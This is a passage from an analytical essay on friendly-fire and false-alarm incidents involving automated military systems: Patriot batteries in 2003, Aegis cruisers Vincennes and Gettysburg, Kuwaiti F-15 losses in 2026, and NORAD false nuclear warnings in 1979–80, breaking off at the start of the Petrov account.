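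Patriot operates in the lower, much busier part of the sky, where friendly aircraft are common and an unusual flight path may be little evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's rules were too brittle for use against aircraft. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, Army guidance ruled out the automatic mode.

The Army changed its mind about automatic operation because ballistic missiles leave crews too little time to work through each step of an interception. In 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to fight Scud missiles. Once the mode was running, operators had few chances to influence the computer. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army later cut the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

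### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did very well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. According to a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let another six Iraqi missiles fall because they were heading for places where they would do no harm.

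Patriot units had no orders to shoot at aircraft in this war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Both of the jets they destroyed had been misclassified as missiles, so the rule against shooting at aircraft did not protect them.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent a coded IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly at about 18,000 feet.

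The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules described anti-radiation missiles very broadly. Engineers had based the description on the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The British inquiry thought the description should have covered only the types Iraq was known to have.

The IFF challenge should have caught the mistake, but the Tornado's transmitter had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning of it. Ground staff had tested the transmitter before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, yet investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. The crew thought their IFF was working, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for flying home without it.

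All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code. The Patriot crew had not loaded it, perhaps because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and had little information about other aircraft in the area. A failed power supply might have stopped the aircraft from sending the simpler code too, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes among the causes.

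The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. A crew with a minute can wait to see what a target does next, but in ten seconds it can hardly do more than accept or reject the symbol on the screen.

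The crew had followed their rules and their training, which had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

### An order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could choose a target but not fire at it. This kept a human in the loop only if everyone remembered that the computer could fire automatically once the launchers came back on.

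On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. The Patriot network showed a nonexistent ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the officer only wanted to be prepared, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher ready fired automatically. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar and found White's aircraft instead.

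Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this account, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then reported a missile too and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the others more confident, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version explains more because it shows how an order could lead to a launch that the officer giving it did not intend. Central Command may have called it an order to launch because a launch followed.

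The agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. As with the votes in Aambø's alliance, two reports are much stronger than one only if they are independent. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars working close together could create "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If both reports had the same cause, the second added almost nothing to the first.

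Ghost tracks were already a known problem. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit during the war. He described screens showing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Once, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

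### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which most things approaching a battery are hostile, but not the war in Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. In 30 days of fighting there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement.

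Suppose that Patriot flags every real missile and wrongly flags only 0.1% of friendly flights. It then raises 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so an alarm is right 9 times in 50, or 18% of the time. (These numbers are an illustration. By coincidence, friendly fire also made up 18% of American Patriot engagements in the war, two out of 11, but that figure measures what the crews shot at, and says nothing about how often an alarm was right.)

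The same software would deserve much more trust in a war with more enemy missiles. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles during those 41,000 flights, 900 of 941 alarms would have been right, or 96%. Crews who learned to trust the system in exercises full of incoming missiles therefore learned a level of trust that was right for the exercises but too high for the actual war.

Better software helps, but false alarms are hard to avoid when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by 4,000 to one. For 99% of alarms to be correct with only nine real missiles, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, an error rate that would look excellent in almost any other field. The Board noted that with 60 batteries monitoring the flights, there were millions of opportunities for a mistake.

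Whether to fire when there is an 18% chance of a real missile depends on how many people each mistake would kill. If a missile would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, and a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, the threshold for firing, H/(H + A), is 2/30, or about 7%. Counting only lives, and assuming that the interceptor works, a Patriot crew with no time to check should fire. The strongest criticism of the 2003 procedures is therefore that they left crews without the means or the habit of checking. A working radio link or a few seconds' wait can make a crew nearly certain whether the target is a missile.

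### Operators as monitors

The Defense Science Board recommended new displays, software and training to give operators more control over Patriot batteries. It also recommended setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairing the encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly. The IFF problems had shown up in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them. Batteries also needed better connections to other systems. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft were supposed to share what they detected, but in practice a battery could be "very much alone".

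More control helps only if people can use it, and Hawley doubts that they can without a great deal of preparation. The general who asked him to investigate described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation had turned Patriot's operators from controllers, who handle each target and so know what is going on, into monitors, who watch a machine do it, usually correctly, for days on end. When something odd happens, a monitor has to work out the situation from the beginning. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone in that position to stay alert.

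Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to "take care of" the unusual and ambiguous cases, which are the hardest. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation" when nobody has checked whether a person can do the remaining work. Tests had shown for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully correct the problem and relied on operators to compensate for it, but the crews' training never covered it.

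Training made matters worse. The Army drilled crews in fixed routines and rewarded speed in its evaluations. Crews had little practice in questioning the computer, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. Its own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Psychologists would expect automation bias in these conditions, and experiments have tested for it in people who work with machine advice.

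Hawley recommends longer and harder training, built around confusing cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system. He argues that automation often increases the need for expertise, although armies tend to buy it hoping to need less. He would keep the automatic mode, because in an attack by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who insisted on checking everything would be overwhelmed, and their distrust would be as dangerous as blind trust was in 2003.

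The Army added oversight to the chain of command and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Yet when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, designed partly to prevent a repeat of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent". The crews in the test had not reached the required standard, so the result does not show that the software was bad. In 2017 Hawley was still seeing such incidents in tests that departed from the script.

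### The price of holding fire

The Air Force controls Patriot's permission to fire. After White's death, without waiting for better training, it barred the batteries from firing at anything, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it.

Asking the controller first would have saved both aircraft if the controller had recognised them, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask. Hawley judged that the order took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries launched no more interceptors in the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept. The restriction therefore caused no deaths, which makes it look safer than it was. If another missile had hit a crowded barracks, many more people might have died than in the two shootdowns.

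A similar restriction was still in force in 2017. The alternative would have been to keep the automatic mode for tracks that could only be ballistic missiles and require outside approval for the rest. That would have worked in the Tornado case, but it would not have saved White, because the false track in his case looked like a ballistic missile. Only better information or a clear "fire" command could have stopped that launch.

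### Software, crews or the Army?

Caplin (2004), the British defence minister responsible for the Tornado report, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". This is true, but it doesn't indicate what to fix first.

Ding attributes the shootdowns mainly to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors worked from requirements fixed years in advance, and the soldiers who would use the system tried it only near the end, when basic changes were too expensive. On this view, the crews of 2003 were given a system whose design made failure likely. Ding compares this explanation with two older theories. One is that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and fast-moving, because parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. This fits the ghost tracks fairly well but not the Tornado shootdown, since testers had already seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The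 other is that organisations can run dangerous technology safely through experience and constant wariness, as the crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines do. Ding doubts that even a crew like that could have done much with so little time and information.

Ding is right about the F/A-18. A design in which "get ready" can mean "fire" will eventually lead even a good officer to fire by mistake. His argument is weaker for the Tornado if the crew had a minute, as the Ministry of Defence says, because a crew practised in handling false alarms could have used that time to wait. It is weakest for Dhahran. Ding writes that a better Army culture could not have prevented that failure, but an order to restart every battery every eight hours would have kept the error to 55 metres. The Army already had the data to support such an order, which required no new software.

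Software was the immediate cause in 1991 and a large part of the cause in 2003. In both cases, someone knew of a weakness, but that knowledge did not reach the people at the console. The organisation was therefore the most important cause. It also determined what the developers heard from users, how long crews trained and which mode they used. Hawley began with the operators and reached much the same conclusion, tracing their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

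Friendly fire would still have been a danger without the Patriot's computer. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15s went down over Kuwait, and all six people on board survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the main suspect is a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that an American F-16 was lost in December to what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

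## Do crews decide better than their computers under attack?

On warships that carry the Aegis combat system, a computer tracks aircraft and the crew decides what they are. The Navy has investigated two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis crews in detail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. By contrast, the person who shot down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026 was apparently a pilot in a cockpit.

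### What Aegis leaves to the crew

The Aegis radar measures the position, course, speed and altitude of many aircraft and missiles at once, at long range. The computer adds any IFF replies, shares the results with other ships over a data link, and displays the combined picture on large screens in the control room. Crews can give the computer rules for labelling what the radar detects. Under one rule on the Vincennes, the computer marked unidentified objects as "assumed enemy" if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

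The Vincennes's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, or an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote after the shootdown that identifying an aircraft's type was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew has to infer the type from the aircraft's height, speed, route, IFF codes and answers to radio calls, and then judge whether it means to attack. Only the captain and one other officer on the Vincennes had the authority to fire.

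### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shootdown and reported his findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners and fighters shared the airport, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there eight days earlier. American intelligence had also warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

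One of the ship's guns jammed during the gun battle, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the control room. The table shows the altitudes Aegis recorded alongside what the crew was saying and doing. Times are in Iranian time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | In the control room |
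|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft as it takes off |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator sees a military IFF code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer suggests it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles | about 10,000 feet | The captain, William Rogers, holds fire and the warnings continue |
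| 10:23 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet | Soon after this, a petty officer begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | under 12 miles | over 12,300 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The airliner climbed the whole way, stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and sent only a civilian IFF code. Its pilot never answered the ship's warnings. The ship sent some on a military frequency, and those on the civilian distress frequency did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to that frequency. Each American ship had only one radio of the type airliners use. It was kept on the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take an hour.

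### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The F-14 report probably began with a design fault in the IFF equipment. After an operator selected an aircraft on the screen, his separate display for IFF codes kept reading replies from where the aircraft had been at that moment. The operator selected Flight 655 as it left the runway at Bandar Abbas and did not move the reading position for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked there could have sent the code he saw, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computer never attached that code to the airliner.

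The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the console of the petty officer who gave it would have shown the altitude rising. He was responsible for passing on information about aircraft, and he repeated the report whenever there was a gap in the talk on the ship's internal circuit. By the end he was shouting. Three other sailors supported him, but it is not clear that they reached the same conclusion independently.

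Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists to help explain the difference between the recordings and the testimony. The specialists, who arrived after the hearings had ended, suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. On this account, once the petty officer believed an F-14 was attacking, he expected it to dive. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer was reading out the falling distance and he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude.

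Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. One supervisor remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it was falling into the sea.

A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using for it. About three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a Vincennes operator briefly called up the details of that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 385. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a number at the same moment, but someone could still have asked about the old number and been given the wrong aircraft's speed.

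The errors soon reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

### Would the right altitude have saved the airliner?

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought one piece of information would probably not have been decisive, because the aircraft was still low enough to attack and Rogers had less than a minute left. Crowe also argued that the F-14 report made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

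Crist's argument about the altitude is stronger. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and chose to wait, so he was still open to evidence. The reported descent was the main new evidence he received before turning the firing key.

The F-14 report also mattered because it changed how many people a mistake seemed likely to kill. Suppose firing at a real attacker would save 37 lives, as many as were lost on the Stark. The threshold for firing is again about 5% if a mistake would kill only a fighter's two crew, but it rises to 290/327, or about 89%, if a mistake would kill 290 people on an airliner. Firing at an unidentified aircraft should therefore have required much stronger evidence of an attack than firing at a confirmed F-14.

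Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, it might not have been attacking. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, so none of the 125 had attacked. In Rogers's defence, his ship was already in a battle, and Iranian fighters had flown in support of a similar battle in April. The previous month was therefore a poor guide to that morning, but it still gave some reason to doubt that the aircraft was attacking.

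The attack on the Stark made waiting seem more dangerous. Afterwards, American commanders received clearer authority to shoot first when an aircraft showed hostile intent. A standing order also labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until someone identified it, a practice Crist ordered his staff to correct. The Stark's crew had expected the approaching aircraft to fly past. The Vincennes's crew expected an attack, partly because of what had happened to the Stark, and mistook an airliner for an attacker.

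### A good system with a bad display?

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that if Rogers had relied only on its data, he "might not have engaged". But the four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not show an aircraft's current altitude, so someone had to select the aircraft and read the figures on a smaller display. Crowe, who tried a mock-up of the control room, wanted vital information moved to the large screens so that captains would not have to look back and forth. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and fixing the IFF display.

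Ding goes further in the later *Machine Failing*, making the same criticism of the Vincennes's software as of Patriot's. He argues that software can pass every technical test and still fail if people cannot easily get the information they need. He also notes that military officers usually run accident inquiries and tend to avoid examining the decisions of senior officials who bought the equipment. This is a good reason to be cautious about Fogarty's praise for Aegis, although Fogarty's own recommendations support part of Ding's argument.

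A better display would have made the mistake easier to catch, but someone would still have had to check it. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on his console and did not check it. He told investigators that he trusted the people making the reports. He also had to handle the ship's radio link to headquarters, and a less experienced officer had taken over his usual job of coordinating air defence. Fogarty found that the petty officer thought this replacement was weak and began to act as a leader himself.

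On the Sides, about 18 miles away, sailors using an older, simpler system recognised the aircraft as a probable airliner, and some were shouting about it. The aircraft was not heading for their ship, and they were not in a gun battle. Their success suggests that pressure and expectation mattered more than equipment quality.

### Two jets mistaken for missiles

Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. As American jets returned to land, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at both.

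TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the two men in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second crew accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Nobody died. According to Air Force Times, the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

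The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The Vincennes's main computer had the right data, but the Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been unreliable and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment sometimes showed out-of-date information or failed to match replies to the right aircraft. A radar plane overhead also had radar problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

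The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over as the jets were returning, and that the jets appeared on the sailors' screens as unknown aircraft. People on the ship also believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing friendly reply makes an aircraft look suspicious unless the crew knows that the IFF is broken, in which case it means almost nothing.

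Other information could have corrected the mistake. Investigators said "multiple data points" showed the jets were friendly, and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Air Force Times reports that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but that the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. TWZ says that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

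The Gettysburg had little practice working with its carrier group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three or four days before the shooting. The ship was in charge of the group's air defence but had no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup means subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a commander is wrong.

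The investigators still put most of the blame on the captain, Justin Hodges, whom the Navy had removed from command in January 2025. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their conclusion that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

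That verdict is fair if, as the investigators concluded, he could have known about the faults. A more careful captain might have held fire that night, but Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that they had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

The third case has the least evidence. In a statement quoted in *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026), US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three F-15Es on 2 March during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The statement does not identify the type of weapon or explain the mistake. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, also listed the losses as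 friendly fire. Neither the US nor Kuwait appears to have published a final investigation.

Press reports give more detail. *Hornet Downs Eagles* (EurAsian Times, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions About* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes footage in which the Kuwaiti jet seems close enough for its pilot to identify at least one of the targets by eye.

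A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots are supposed to check for a friendly IFF reply first and, if there is none, look at the aircraft. It is not clear whether the F-15s' IFF was on. Kuwait's forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, another former pilot wondered whether a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see", but thought even that was barely plausible.

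If the video is real, being close enough to see the target did not prevent the mistake. These accounts do not establish what the pilot believed or what his instruments showed.

### Would more automation have helped?

| Incident | What the equipment reported | What people believed | Likely effect of automatic firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and one stray military code | An F-14 was diving at them | Better or worse, depending on the rules |
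| Gettysburg | Unknown aircraft, with unreliable IFF | Cruise missiles were approaching | Probably no better |
| Kuwait | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

An automatic Vincennes would have spared the airliner if its rules required a dive or a confirmed military code before firing, since the main computer recorded neither. Rules based on the American standing order could have led it to fire, because the aircraft came from Iran, flew towards the ship and did not answer. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes and followed airline routes, so a rule that spared every aircraft doing so would have given an attacker an easy disguise.

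On the Gettysburg, automatic firing would have used the same faulty IFF and might have fired at the third jet too. Automatic checks would have been more useful. A computer could have warned each new shift that the IFF was failing, compared the unknown tracks with the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air, and blocked a launch until someone resolved the discrepancy. On the Vincennes, a similar check could have flagged a spoken report that an aircraft was "descending" when its recorded altitude was rising. Both checks would have left the decision to fire with the captain.

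A lock that stops a pilot from firing at an aircraft that sends a valid friendly reply might have helped over Kuwait, but only if the F-15s were sending one and the Kuwaiti jet could read it. A lock that also blocked fire at every aircraft that sent no reply would protect enemy aircraft too.

Stress and expectation are plausible causes of the two ship incidents, and perhaps of the one over Kuwait. In all three, an attack or a recent loss had made people expect another. But investigators looked for the causes after they knew the outcome, and crews under the same pressure often decide correctly. To learn how much stress matters, researchers would need to compare these crews with others who faced similar threats and rightly held fire.

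The three cases do not show whether people or computers make fewer mistakes overall, because they were chosen for being mistakes. A correct decision to hold fire rarely leads to an inquiry. American ships challenged those 150 aircraft in the month before the Vincennes incident without shooting any of them down. An automatic system that wrongly fired at 2% of them would have shot down three.

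## Who caught the false alarms of nuclear attack?

American officials investigated several false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980, and many of their papers are now public. People caught the errors, in most cases by checking a second source of data and finding no sign of an attack. People often conclude from these alarms that human judgement saved the world from faulty computers, but a written rule could require the same check.

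### How a warning reaches the president

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its engines shortly after launch, and radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls this use of two different physical effects a critical part of the design because each kind of sensor can check the other.

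Waiting for the second sensor takes time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers, the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would lose ten minutes or more. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive much sooner, and an early warning system against them gave only three to seven minutes.

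In 1980 warnings went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado; the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's backup. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four, and NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the data that came directly from the sensors.

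Officers assessed a warning in up to three conference calls. Duty officers held the first call to look at the data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second brought in more senior officers and started measures to protect the forces, such as preparing aircraft to take off. A third would have brought in the president, but as of October 1980 nobody had convened one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 first-level calls about possible threats to North America, and Hart and Goldwater count four second-level calls.

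Two of those four alarms involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles in a training exercise, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference call ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles would land in the Soviet far east. The other two alarms came from NORAD's computers.

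### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, the false warning came from software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive considers a distortion.

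The attack looked realistic because it was designed to. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning did not seem to be a local glitch, because other command centres had it on their screens too. But all those screens were showing data from the same NORAD computer, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The direct lines from the sensors exposed the mistake, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter in a memo in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. By Brown's account, the second-level call established that the attack was false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

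By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the alarm also reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Both accounts could be true if the crews got ready without a formal change of alert. Brown also had a reason to reassure the president. A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This conflicts with Brown's figure of six minutes. If the posting is right, NORAD believed its computer for longer than Brown told Carter.

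NORAD responded by moving its software tests to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### A chip that wrote twos

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required. The display cleared, but soon it showed land-based missiles. Then the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles.

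Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts rejected the warning within minutes. The direct sensor lines were quiet, and the numbers differed between posts and did not follow the pattern of a real attack. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a second-level call mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, the call itself prompted the emergency command plane in the Pacific to take off. According to the times in a Pentagon paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, the call ended about half an hour after the first false missiles appeared.

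The cause was apparently a 46-cent chip. NORAD continually sent messages to the other posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was replacing some zeros with twos, and NORAD's own staff could not see what they were sending. A smaller version of the fault had appeared on 28 May. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again.

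One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom telephoned his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places the call in November 1979, and Gates blamed an exercise tape, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the faulty chip behind that alarm produced numbers made of twos and zeros, such as 2,200. On either date, Brzezinski favoured retaliation until he heard about the other warning systems.

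Hart and Goldwater nonetheless credited "the human part" of the system with preventing any irrevocable reaction. They also asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of the false data. Officers may be slow to believe an alarm if they have just dismissed another. Confusion also continued at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the warning was false.

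After June, NORAD and SAC made much of what their officers had done standard procedure. NORAD gave its test messages a different format and added a display of everything it was sending out. SAC had previously sent crews to their bombers on any indication of attack, but under most conditions its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

### Petrov's five missiles

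Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow. He later said that he and his team were in shock for the first 15 seconds. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, in Peace Magazine, reports that he took less than five minutes to decide that the alarm was false.

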